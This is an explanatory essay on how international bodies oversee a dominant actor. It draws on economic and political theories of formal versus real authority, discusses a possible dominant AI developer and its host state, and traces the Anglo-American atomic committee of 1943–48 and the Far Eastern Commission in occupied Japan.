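# International oversight of a dominant AI developer: when formal authority changes practice

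## Formal authority and effective control

International oversight means that a body from outside a country, usually one that several states have set up, supervises what a state or company does there. Governments have tried it with nuclear material, military occupation, satellites and public money. Interest in it has revived with artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems, and those systems affect people in every country.

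A body can have the right to supervise without being able to do so. A treaty may entitle a committee to approve every important decision but give it no inspectors, no access to the site and no means of stopping the work. Its members then learn of decisions after they are made, or approve them because they know too little to object. Eight bodies, from a wartime committee on the atomic bomb to the European Commission in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, provide evidence of how far formal authority can exceed effective control and what has sometimes narrowed the gap.

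### Terms and questions

*Formal authority* is the right to decide, inspect, approve or punish, as written in a treaty, law, charter or contract. *Effective control* is the practical ability to decide what happens, which comes from having the sites, staff, information, money or machines. The *dominant actor* is the one state or company that holds effective control of an activity. An overseer has *influence* when the dominant actor does something it would not have done without the overseer. Oversight is *nominal* when the overseer's formal authority is much larger than its influence.

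Two further terms help explain why some overseers have influence and others do not. The *default rule* determines what happens until the overseer decides. Delay hurts the dominant actor if work must wait for approval, but hurts the overseer if work may continue. *Leverage* is something the dominant actor needs that the overseer or its members can withhold, such as a raw material, a market or a payment.

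Four questions apply to every case: what the charter granted, who held effective control, what the body tried to change, and what changed. The third is easy to skip, but it matters because a record may be free of conflict only because the body asked for nothing.

### How an overseer loses decisions it has the right to make

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole model this gap mathematically. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They focus on firms, where shareholders have limited control over directors and top executives often rubber-stamp divisions' proposals, but they also list a supranational authority and a country among the hierarchies they have in mind.

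In the model, an overseer and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and each knows that at least one would be very bad for it. Both investigate, which takes effort, and no amount of effort guarantees success. The overseer learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate likewise succeeds with probability *e*. The subordinate then proposes a project or none, and the overseer, who alone has formal authority, decides.

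An informed overseer picks the project it likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed. An uninformed overseer approves an informed subordinate's proposal, because the proposal benefits the overseer on average, while a blind choice might result in one of the very bad projects. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. If the overseer is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the overseer decides with probability *E*, the subordinate decides in practice with probability (1−*E*)*e*, and no project goes ahead with probability (1−*E*)(1−*e*).

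Suppose that *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9. The overseer itself decides in 10% of cases. In 81% (0.9 × 0.9) it ratifies the subordinate's choice, and in the remaining 9% no project goes ahead. The minutes would still record the overseer as the author of every approval. If *E* rises to 0.5 and *e* stays at 0.9, the overseer decides in 50% of cases and the subordinate in 45%, and 5% end without a project.

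The overseer loses less by ratifying when its aims are closer to the subordinate's. Aghion and Tirole measure this closeness with α, the average value to the overseer of the subordinate's favourite project as a share of the value of the overseer's own favourite. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the badly informed overseer with *E* at 0.1 still obtains about 83% of its best possible result if α is 0.9. If α is 0.2, it obtains about 26%.

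Holding *e* constant while *E* rises is a simplification. In the full model, closer supervision lowers *e*, because a subordinate who expects the overseer to take the decision puts less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole treat this as a drawback, since firms want their staff to show initiative. They contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer checks simply improve behaviour. International oversight is closer to the monitoring case when a body looks for a known offence, such as the diversion of nuclear material, and closer to Aghion and Tirole's model when it must judge plans of a kind nobody has drawn up before.

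Formal authority can also lead subordinates to tell an overseer less. A subordinate who shares early information makes it easier for the overseer to investigate, and so becomes more likely to lose the decision. In the model, the subordinate gains from sharing only if the overseer's favourite project is worth more to the subordinate than *e* times their own favourite. If *e* is 0.9, the overseer's favourite must be worth more than 90% as much to the subordinate as their own. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule does not have this reason to withhold information.

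Other conditions shift real authority further towards the subordinate. An overseer with many activities to supervise has less attention for each. The more urgent a decision, the sooner the overseer stops checking and approves it. When several overseers share the benefit of an investigation, each has some reason to leave the work to the rest, and a rule requiring unanimity makes intervention harder still. But overseers with conflicting aims may veto more often, and each may investigate for itself because it does not trust the others. An international committee with a small staff, a heavy agenda and a unanimity rule still has most of these handicaps.

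The default rule in the basic model favours the overseer, because no project starts without its approval. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that this gives even an uninformed overseer bargaining power. It can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out a harmful project, provided it can verify the evidence. They also examine the opposite arrangement, in which the subordinate may start without permission and the overseer can only stop the work afterwards, which involves some loss. The overseer then intervenes only when the harm it has found exceeds the loss from stopping, so smaller harms go ahead even when it knows about them.

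The same paper warns against measuring influence by counting vetoes. A subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, so an overseer that rarely vetoes anything could be very weak or very strong. To tell which, researchers need evidence of what the dominant actor wanted beforehand.

### When the overseer's decisions are not obeyed

All of these results rest on the assumption that the subordinate complies once the overseer has decided. This is reasonable inside a firm but doubtful between states. In Aghion and Tirole's words, the holder of formal authority "can always reverse" a subordinate's decision.

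*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) models a superior who cannot do the work and must give orders to a worker who may disobey. If the worker does disobey, the superior's main remedy is to dismiss the worker and pay for a replacement. Workers who are expensive to replace, or who do not mind looking for another job, therefore end up with more freedom, even when they know no more than their superior. One example is a university dean who sets teaching standards that tenured professors apply half-heartedly. The economists also found, in surveys of American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002, that workers had more autonomy where firms found them costly to replace.

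A hypothetical example, which comes from neither paper, shows how much obedience matters. If the subordinate obeys only a fifth of the decisions of the better-informed overseer, whose *E* is 0.5, that overseer gets its way in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of cases. The ignorant overseer got the same result with *E* at 0.1 and full obedience.

An international overseer is usually in a weaker position than the dean. It can seldom dismiss the dominant actor, and often no other state or company could take over the work. It is left with leverage, which works only if its members can bear the consequences of using it.

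### Why powerful states accept rules and then override them

A dominant actor may comply with a well-informed oversight body for years, until a matter arises that the actor cares about intensely. *Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, builds a theory around such moments. Its central case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. The United States had only 17% of the votes, but Stone argues that it could control the Fund.

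He explains this as an unwritten bargain. A state that can do well outside an organisation, by acting alone or moving the issue to another forum, cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly damage its interests. Weaker states can make that promise because they have no better alternative. They therefore let the leading power take temporary control when its interests are strongly affected. In return, they get a larger share of votes and other formal rights in ordinary times than their strength would earn them.

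Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power means having attractive alternatives to the organisation, and it works best when a state never has to use them openly. Formal power means votes, vetoes and seats on committees. Informal power is the ability to get results by going outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation or shaping the agenda before anyone votes, though doing so has drawbacks.

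Each override harms the leading power, mostly through bad publicity, and if it overrides too often, the other members may decide that membership is no longer worthwhile. But if overriding becomes too damaging, the leading power may itself disengage. The design of the body also matters. Stone expects informal pressure to work best on officials with wide discretion and least well on courts, which have to justify their judgments by legal reasoning.

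Scholars disagree about whether power explains departures from formal rules. Most contributors to the journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013 found evidence that informal practices serve powerful countries. Kleine disputed this for lawmaking in the European Union, and attributed departures from the voting rules there to governments' need to accommodate one another's domestic political difficulties while deterring unjustified requests for special treatment.

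If ignorance is the overseer's main problem, as Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests, better access and more inspectors should increase its influence on all matters. Stone's theory instead implies that a body may have influence on routine matters but lose it when the dominant actor's vital interests are at stake, however much the body knows. The IMF may be a favourable case for the overseer, since it has its own staff and money for the leading power to capture. Many supervisory bodies have neither, so the dominant actor can carry on without them.

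### What a dominant AI developer would be

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 several companies compete at that level and none dominates. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's intelligence index at its maximum setting, while at a more moderate setting the leading models tie at 62 points. The order is different on the Arena platform, where users vote without knowing which model they are judging. The Arena ranking for 23–29 November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), had Google in the first three places, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in the next six, with only 26 points between first and tenth. OpenAI and China's Alibaba were in the top ten for web development.

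Competitors outside this group are not far behind. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the proprietary frontier.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, pointed out in July 2026 that the best models are those the top companies have just finished training and have not disclosed. One company could therefore pull well ahead before any public ranking showed it.

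A single company could therefore become dominant. If anyone is dominant now, it is the *host state*, the state that can directly apply its law and force to the developer. For the leading AI companies, that is the United States.

Control over AI has two layers. The company controls the models, the computers and the staff, and the host state controls the company, within limits. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes a similar division, in which states have power over markets, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, while a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

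The host state's oversight became much more visible in 2026, especially in June, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all users. An executive order earlier that month had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government now runs the equivalent of a mandatory licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. If so, the government's practical control goes well beyond its formal authority, which is the reverse of nominal oversight.

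The company also has real control over how its model is used. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its model Claude for any lawful military purpose. According to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, the company refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts issued conflicting rulings on that designation. The government could shut the company out of new defence contracts, but it had not obtained unrestricted use of Claude.

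The layers often work together. On 3 December 2026 the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government thus obtained commitments and dates, but the companies hire the auditors and hold the evidence the auditors will need. The arrangement does not include Chinese developers. The administration's separate framework for reviewing new models relies on voluntary cooperation and was not designed for them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

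An international body overseeing an American developer has to deal with both the company and the US government. The company might admit inspectors, only for the government to forbid it to show them anything. Or the government might sign a treaty and then find that only the company's engineers can tell whether the company is complying.

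## The Combined Policy Committee and the Manhattan Project, 1943–1948

The US government was the dominant actor in the earliest of the eight cases. Its Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and President Franklin Roosevelt had promised Britain in writing that the United States would not use them against anyone else without British consent. Both governments complied with this formally during the war. By January 1948, American officials had negotiated an end to the promise under pressure from senators who had not known about it.

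### What the Quebec Agreement granted

Britain began work on a bomb in 1941 under the code name Tube Alloys, but the American project soon overtook it, as Ruane recounts in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*. Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill merged the two projects at Quebec on 19 August 1943, an early example of the pooled development that some people now propose for advanced AI.

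The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), available from Atomic Archive, begins with promises by the United States and Britain not to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against third parties without each other's consent, and not to give third parties information unless both agreed. A fourth article let the American president set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war, because the United States was carrying most of the burden of production.

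The fifth article set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. It acted "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the text does not provide for a voting rule or inspectors. The two governments decided whether to consent to the bomb's use, and officials came to record that consent in the committee.

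Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information, and scientists working on the same research could share it fully. The two sides would share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants only if it helped finish the bomb as early as possible, and the committee had to approve the arrangements for sharing it.

### Who held the plants and the secrets

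The United States had the large plants and paid for most of the work. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic papers for the US Secretary of War in 1945, described the British position to Johnson (1990) in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*. At least two dozen leading British scientists joined the project, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and elsewhere, but the Americans kept them out of the plutonium work in Chicago and away from the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford. Arneson said the British had only "bits and pieces" about manufacturing. Britain would thus consent to the use of plutonium bombs, such as the one dropped on Nagasaki, without access to the plants that made the plutonium.

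Britain did have something to offer. A British report that a bomb was feasible had spurred the Americans to organise their own project, and British cooperation helped secure uranium. In June 1944 the two governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy ore jointly. By December 1945 the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of uranium and thorium deposits wherever they lay, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*.

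### How Britain gave its consent

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reconstructs the British side from the archives. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, told London that the Americans would soon want an answer. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, asked for Churchill's view on 2 May. Churchill replied on 21 May but did not return Anderson's draft instructions until 18 June. He initialled the final text on 1 July according to Hymans, or 2 July according to Ruane.

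The committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) deal with consent in one short item. Wilson said that Britain agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and added that Churchill might want to discuss it with President Harry Truman at the coming Potsdam conference. The committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, then told the members what he had advised Truman to say to Stalin about the bomb.

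The British answer set no conditions on targets, timing or warning. Hymans points out that it covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any other Japanese city the Americans might choose, and that it came twelve days before the first test explosion.

The timing suggests that Britain did not shape the American plan before approving it. Counting vetoes would not show this because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, an overseer that never refuses may have shaped the plan in advance. According to Ruane, the Americans had chosen the first target by June 1945 without consulting Britain. Churchill told Parliament in August that he and Truman had made the decision together at Potsdam, but Ruane concludes that he approved plans the Americans had already settled. Truman later wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his, in a passage quoted in the US State Department's *Editor's Note*.

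The British did change the publicity. Arneson told Johnson that he had tried to rank the scientists' contributions in his draft of Stimson's public report but deleted the passage at the request of the British.

### Whether Britain could have refused

Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought London had little choice. In Hymans' summary of their view, Britain was too weak in the Pacific war to do more than rubber-stamp American wishes, and it hoped compliance would earn cooperation after the war. Ruane adds that Britain's legal position was also weak. British officials asked through a back channel in Washington and learned that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. He regards the eventual American request for consent as more a courtesy than the fulfilment of an obligation.

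Hymans disputes the idea that the British had no wish to intervene. In March 1944 Anderson warned Churchill that the alternative to international control was an arms race with the Soviet Union. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs, and suggested inviting the Soviet Union to help design the controls. Churchill refused, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside the proposal to brief more people. Anderson and his colleagues then helped the Danish physicist Niels Bohr put the case to Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August. The two leaders rejected it in a memorandum they drew up at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September 1944. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, later went to Stimson on his own initiative to raise the possibility of giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

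Very few people in London knew enough to object. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister during the Potsdam conference, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. The chiefs of staff knew too little to form a considered opinion. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer is ignorant because investigation failed, but in Britain Churchill deliberately kept most of the government ignorant, and the few advisers who had the facts could not persuade him.

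Historians disagree about his motives. Some argue he already saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks he valued the joint project mainly as a step towards permanent Anglo-American union, and did not grasp the weapon's importance until he read the full test report on 22 July. He took weeks to answer Anderson, which fits Hymans's view better, though it is indirect evidence.

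A British refusal in July 1945 would probably not have stopped the bombing. The Americans had the weapons and a target, and did not think the promise bound Truman. Even Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing a course Washington was determined to take. On a related matter, Churchill urged Roosevelt in February 1945, and Truman on 18 July, to soften the demand for unconditional surrender, and both rejected the idea at the time.

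Hymans has a stronger case about 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled and British officials hoped to influence it through early talks. Churchill prevented those talks, so Britain's best opportunity had passed by September 1944, about seven months before Wilson told London that the Americans would want an answer.

### How cooperation broke down

The war's end removed the agreement's main purpose. In November 1945 Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, met Truman in Washington and signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The committee was to work out the details. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent Arneson and a colleague to meet the British with the instruction "don't give an inch, but be polite about it".

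In December the committee appointed three people to draft an agreement that would completely replace the Quebec Agreement. The talks stalled within months. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* lists the American objections. The new United Nations Charter required members to register international agreements, and a published atomic pact might damage negotiations on worldwide control. Britain had also announced that it would build plutonium reactors, and American officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

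In April 1946 the British proposed recording the new terms in the committee's minutes. The American members, with Canadian support, replied that this too would need registering. Attlee then appealed to Truman, arguing that Britain had given up its own wartime work and that the Americans were happy to cooperate over raw materials, where they gained, but not over information. Truman answered that the phrase "full and effective" covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Correspondence in US State Department files (1946) shows that King declined to back Attlee's interpretation.

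In *Dissenting Visions*, Roitto (2015) argues that the Americans used their atomic advantage against Britain to strengthen their post-war position. He also attributes some of the failure of secret collaboration to Britain, where questions in Parliament made it harder to pursue.

On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It placed atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a protected category of "Restricted Data". Arneson judged that the Act essentially ruled out any meaningful exchange with Britain. The effect on Britain was severe, but Congress had not knowingly broken a promise, because its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not learn the terms of the Quebec Agreement until 12 May 1947.

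### The senators and the uranium

That day Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, read the terms to the joint committee. Four decades later, Arneson recalled that the members erupted in anger and several walked out at the thought of asking another country's permission to use the bomb. Documents from the time confirm the hostility but not the walkout. An annex to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, in particular, had pressed hard to remove the clause.

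The State Department wanted more than that. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new uranium ore equally. Britain's programme was small, so it had accumulated a stockpile of about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. The stockpile gave Britain leverage, which helps explain why the Americans reconvened the Combined Policy Committee in December 1947, ten months after its previous meeting.

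The Americans also had leverage, because Britain needed money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, and Congress had to approve it. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg's warning that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the atomic talks failed to meet American aims. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, told the committee that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on aid.

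Lovett (1948) recounted in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* that the British delegates arrived with instructions not to give up a single pound of the ore stockpile. Midway through the talks, they went home to consult and returned ready to agree. Lovett credited a frank argument that no Western country would be secure if American bomb production suffered. He did not mention the aid, so it is uncertain how far Vandenberg's threat moved British ministers. He described British resistance over the ore but not over the right of consent.

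The two sides settled on 7 January 1948. Lovett's statement and Arneson's accounts give the main changes:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Each country needed the other's consent | No consent needed |
| British commercial use | US president set the terms | Restriction removed |
| New uranium ore | Equal shares | All Belgian Congo output to the United States for two years |
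| British stockpile | About 3,200 tons | Cut to current operating needs |
| Technical information | Little of value after the McMahon Act | Nine agreed areas, within the limits of national law |

Britain's clearest gain was commercial freedom. It also kept its place in joint ore buying and on the committee, which continued to meet. The information Britain received was worth less than the list of nine areas suggests. Lovett told Congress, "We stand to learn more than we give." When an American metallurgist was due to discuss plutonium with the British, on one of the agreed subjects, senators protested and the US Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the discussion. The Americans had resumed negotiations because they wanted uranium, and this won Britain some concessions, but the Americans obtained both the ore and the end of the veto.

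They recorded the settlement as a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, in the committee's minutes. Lovett's lawyers advised that this form did not need the Senate's approval. The American members had rejected almost the same device when Britain proposed it in 1946.

### Whether a secret veto could have lasted

Secrecy allowed Roosevelt to make a promise that Congress, judging by its later reaction, would have refused to approve. It also meant that few people could defend the promise later. By the end of July 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office, and American officials treated the agreement as binding only on the men who had signed it. Some of Roosevelt's own advisers feared that he had exceeded his war powers. Responsible American officials did not even have an authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, which promised full collaboration after the war, and had to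 ask the British for one, as the US State Department notes.

Arneson thought that the veto had made some sense in 1943, when Germany might have answered an American atomic attack by striking Britain, but made none after the war. Yet Britain would have been just as exposed in a war with the Soviet Union, and American officials had cited that exposure as a reason to withhold plutonium technology. The American government's relationship with Congress, however, had changed. During the war, a few congressional leaders had approved the project's money without asking many questions. After the war, the government needed Congress to pass legislation on atomic energy and aid for Europe, and it could not keep a restriction on American weapons hidden from the legislators responsible for both.

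Britain struggled to get even a weaker promise in writing. Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950 after Truman's remarks to the press raised fears that he might use the bomb in China. According to Jessup, Truman assured him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. American officials then had the assurance removed from the minutes the two governments exchanged, though the British kept it in their own files.

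Technical cooperation recovered through open legislation. Arneson told Johnson that Congress loosened the McMahon Act for Canada in 1951 and for NATO allies in 1954. He understood that a 1958 amendment had restored full cooperation with Britain and Canada. None of the amendments he described restored Britain's veto.

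## The Far Eastern Commission and the occupation of Japan, 1945–1952

Eleven countries formed the Far Eastern Commission to make policy for occupied Japan. Unlike the Combined Policy Committee, which worked in secret and without a voting rule, the commission had a published charter, a voting rule and the right to review what the occupation authorities did. The charter forbade the United States to issue orders on a new constitution, the most important reform of the occupation, until the commission agreed. But American officers wrote the constitution before the commission had met.

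American forces occupied Japan after its surrender in 1945. Their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, held the title Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP) and gave his orders to the Japanese government, which stayed in place. By the end of that year his headquarters had freed the press, released political prisoners and begun a purge of wartime leaders, as Daniels (1976) recounts in *Nationalist China in the Allied Council*. His staff had arrived with detailed plans, which the other Allies lacked.

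The United States was willing to consult its allies but wanted the controlling voice. The Soviet Union claimed a share in both making policy and carrying it out. According to *The Establishment of the Far Eastern Commission* (1951), the two governments negotiated for four months before compromising at a conference in Moscow in December 1945.

### What the Moscow terms granted

The State Department telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in Australia (Minter)* (1945) gives the commission's terms of reference in full. The members were the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, China, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India and the Philippines. Together they would set the policies and standards by which Japan had to fulfil the terms of surrender. Any member could ask the commission to review a directive to MacArthur, or an action of his that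 involved policy. The commission had no authority over military operations or territorial changes, and it had to respect the chain of command from Washington to MacArthur.

A decision needed a majority of all the representatives, or at least six votes, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. Each of these four therefore had a veto. The American government would turn each policy decision into a directive and send it to MacArthur, who had to carry it out.

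The United States could also issue *interim directives* on urgent matters that no commission policy yet covered, and these applied until the commission acted. But it needed the commission's agreement before sending MacArthur a directive on three subjects: fundamental changes to the Japanese constitution, changes to the system of Allied control, and a change of the Japanese government as a whole.

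The commission sat in Washington. The Moscow conference created a second body, the Allied Council for Japan, to advise MacArthur in Tokyo. Its terms are in the War Department's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC [MacArthur] from Washington (War)* (1945). MacArthur or his deputy chaired the council and held the American seat. The Soviet Union and China had one member each, and a fourth member jointly represented the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and India. MacArthur had to consult the council before issuing important orders, if circumstances permitted, but the decision was his. He had to withhold an order only if a member objected to how he was carrying out a commission policy on one of the three exempt subjects.

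### Why the veto favoured whoever had already acted

Even if ten members of the commission wanted to change a directive MacArthur was already carrying out, they could not do so without the American vote. If the Soviet Union vetoed a new policy the United States had proposed, Washington could still issue an interim directive, provided the matter was urgent and no commission policy covered it. The commission could later replace that directive only with American consent. The United States could therefore use its veto to protect its own orders, while the three other members with vetoes could block the commission but could not stop MacArthur.

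| Matter before the commission | What happened if the members could not agree |
|---|---|
| A directive already in force | MacArthur went on carrying it out |
| An urgent matter without a commission policy | The United States could issue an interim directive |
| A new American directive on the constitution | The United States could not issue it |
| A constitution adopted by the Japanese themselves | The terms did not say |

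Australia's envoy in Washington saw most of this within two weeks of the Moscow conference. Eggleston (1946), in *Eggleston to Evatt*, told his foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, that free use of the veto would make the commission ineffective and that MacArthur could meanwhile continue his present policy. He also noticed that nobody had specifically validated the directives MacArthur already had, and that the council could hold up orders on the constitution only where the commission had already made a policy. He asked what would happen if it had made none.

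The United States also controlled the channel to Tokyo. When the commission made a decision about food for Japan in April 1946, the American government told MacArthur but sent him no directive, because it did not consider the decision a matter of policy. Evatt observed that MacArthur could now say "with perfect logic" that the decision did not bind him (Australian Legation in Washington, *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs*, 1946).

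### A constitution before the first meeting

In January 1946 delegates from the commission's advisory predecessor visited Tokyo. On the 17th they asked MacArthur's Government Section, the branch that dealt with Japan's political institutions, about revising the constitution, and its officers replied that they were not working on it. On the 29th MacArthur told them that the Moscow agreement had taken the matter out of his hands. The National Diet Library's *Establishing Far Eastern Commission and its Meetings with GHQ* records both conversations.

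Three days later the head of the Government Section, Brigadier General Courtney Whitney, advised MacArthur that he still had the power to pursue constitutional change. The SCAP Government Section's *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* (1946) argues that the Allies had authorised him to enforce the surrender terms, which required a democratic government, and that Japan could not have one without changing its constitution. It adds that a commission policy on the subject would bind him, but the commission had made none. The Moscow terms barred Washington from sending him a new directive on the constitution, but he could still act under the directives he already had.

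That left the Allied Council, which could delay an "order". Whitney argued that the word implied compulsion, so it did not cover MacArthur's approval of a draft submitted by the Japanese government. He said the commission could still review the approval afterwards, but did not mention that it could reverse it only with the American vote.

The argument worked only if MacArthur moved before the commission made a policy. Whitney's staff knew from the visiting delegates how interested the commission was, according to the National Diet Library's *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform, February 1, 1946* (2003). They wrote a complete constitution in less than two weeks. On 13 February Whitney gave copies to Japanese ministers, including the future prime minister Shigeru Yoshida, and waited in the garden while they read. When one of the Japanese party came out to join him,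 Whitney said he was "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy", according to *Record of events on 13 February*. That meeting is hard to reconcile with a legal theory that MacArthur merely approved what the Japanese had submitted.

The commission held its first meeting on 26 February. In early March the Japanese government published an outline of the new constitution, and MacArthur publicly endorsed it.

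### The commission asks to see the draft

On 20 March 1946 the commission decided unanimously that it must have a chance to "pass upon the final draft" of the constitution before the Diet, Japan's parliament, approved it. The Far Eastern Commission's *Draft Constitution* (1946) also asked MacArthur to tell the Japanese people that they could consider other drafts, because members feared voters would mistake his endorsement for that of all the Allies. According to the Australian Legation in Washington, Australian diplomats cabled the text home and suggested that their representative in Tokyo check whether the American Joint Chiefs of Staff passed it on accurately.

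Further requests achieved little. The commission asked MacArthur to postpone the general election of 10 April so that voters would have more time to consider the constitution, but the election went ahead. On election day the commission asked him to send an officer to Washington to explain his plans. He answered that he could not spare one, that nobody outside Tokyo could judge the situation, and that no other officer could represent his views. The commission did not learn of this reply until 31 May. A few days later it received a long statement in which he denied that it could require prior approval of anything he or the Japanese government did to carry out the surrender terms.

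MacArthur was more forthcoming with William Macmahon Ball, the Australian who represented the four Commonwealth countries on the Allied Council. Ball (1946) reported in *Ball to Evatt* that, by MacArthur's account, the Japanese had asked for his ideas on the preamble and he had been dismayed to find them using a translation of what he dictated. MacArthur presented this as the full history of his dealings with the Japanese on the constitution, but there is nothing in Ball's record of it about a complete American draft. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a subordinate will hold back information in this way when sharing it might lose him a decision.

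On 2 July the commission at last adopted a substantive policy, *Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution* (1946), which called for popular sovereignty, universal suffrage, independent courts and a civilian cabinet, and for the Japanese to abolish the monarchy or make it more democratic. This is weak evidence of influence. According to the National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission, "Basic Principles for a New Japanese Constitution"* (2003), the commission had based the principles on an American policy paper that MacArthur had received six months earlier, and he had no objection to them. He did have their publication suppressed, so that the Allies would not appear to have forced the reform on Japan.

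### A dispute over silence

In July the members argued about whether the constitution could take effect if the commission took no action. Ten of the eleven representatives accepted a draft rule under which it would take effect unless the commission had disapproved it. The Soviet representative wanted to require the commission's approval first.

Changing a few words would have shifted the veto's advantage from the United States to the Soviet Union. Under the majority's wording, the constitution would take effect unless the Commission disapproved it. Disapproval needed the American vote, so the United States could ensure that the constitution took effect. If the wording had instead required approval, which needed the Soviet vote, Moscow could have blocked the constitution indefinitely.

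The American position came from a draft by General Frank McCoy, the American representative and the commission's chairman. In *The Chairman of the Far Eastern Commission (McCoy) to the Assistant Secretary*, McCoy (1946) accepted that the commission could examine the constitution and insist on changes if it conflicted with the surrender terms. But he held that the Japanese were competent to adopt a constitution themselves. An American directive on the subject would have needed the commission's agreement, but he thought no directive was necessary. His argument resembles Whitney's, although McCoy left the commission more room to object before the constitution took effect.

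### Two demands with different results

The commission used that leeway in September. Article 9 of the draft constitution renounced war and banned armed forces. In August, MacArthur had raised with Yoshida the commission's principle that ministers should be civilians. The Japanese government replied that a country without soldiers did not need such a rule, and headquarters agreed to leave it out. The Diet's lower house then amended Article 9 so that the ban on forces served "to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph".

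At a commission meeting on 21 September, the Chinese delegation pointed out that Japan might now claim forces for some other purpose, such as self-defence, were legal. Four days later the commission again required that all ministers be civilians. Whitney told Yoshida of this, and the upper house added the rule to Article 66, for which its members had to adopt a new Japanese word for "civilian", *bunmin*. The National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission, "Further Policies relating to a New Japanese Constitution"* sets out this sequence, which is the best evidence that the commission had influence. Headquarters had already agreed to omit the rule and reversed itself because the commission insisted.

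Evatt also proposed reviewing the constitution after the Japanese had tried it out. When Ball mentioned this to MacArthur in June, the general strode about the room, trembling and shouting that it was "completely destructive" and that the Russians had inspired it. The commission nevertheless adopted the proposal unanimously on 17 October. Its *Provisions for the Review of a New Japanese Constitution* (1946) stated that the Diet and the commission would each review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect, and that the commission might require a referendum.

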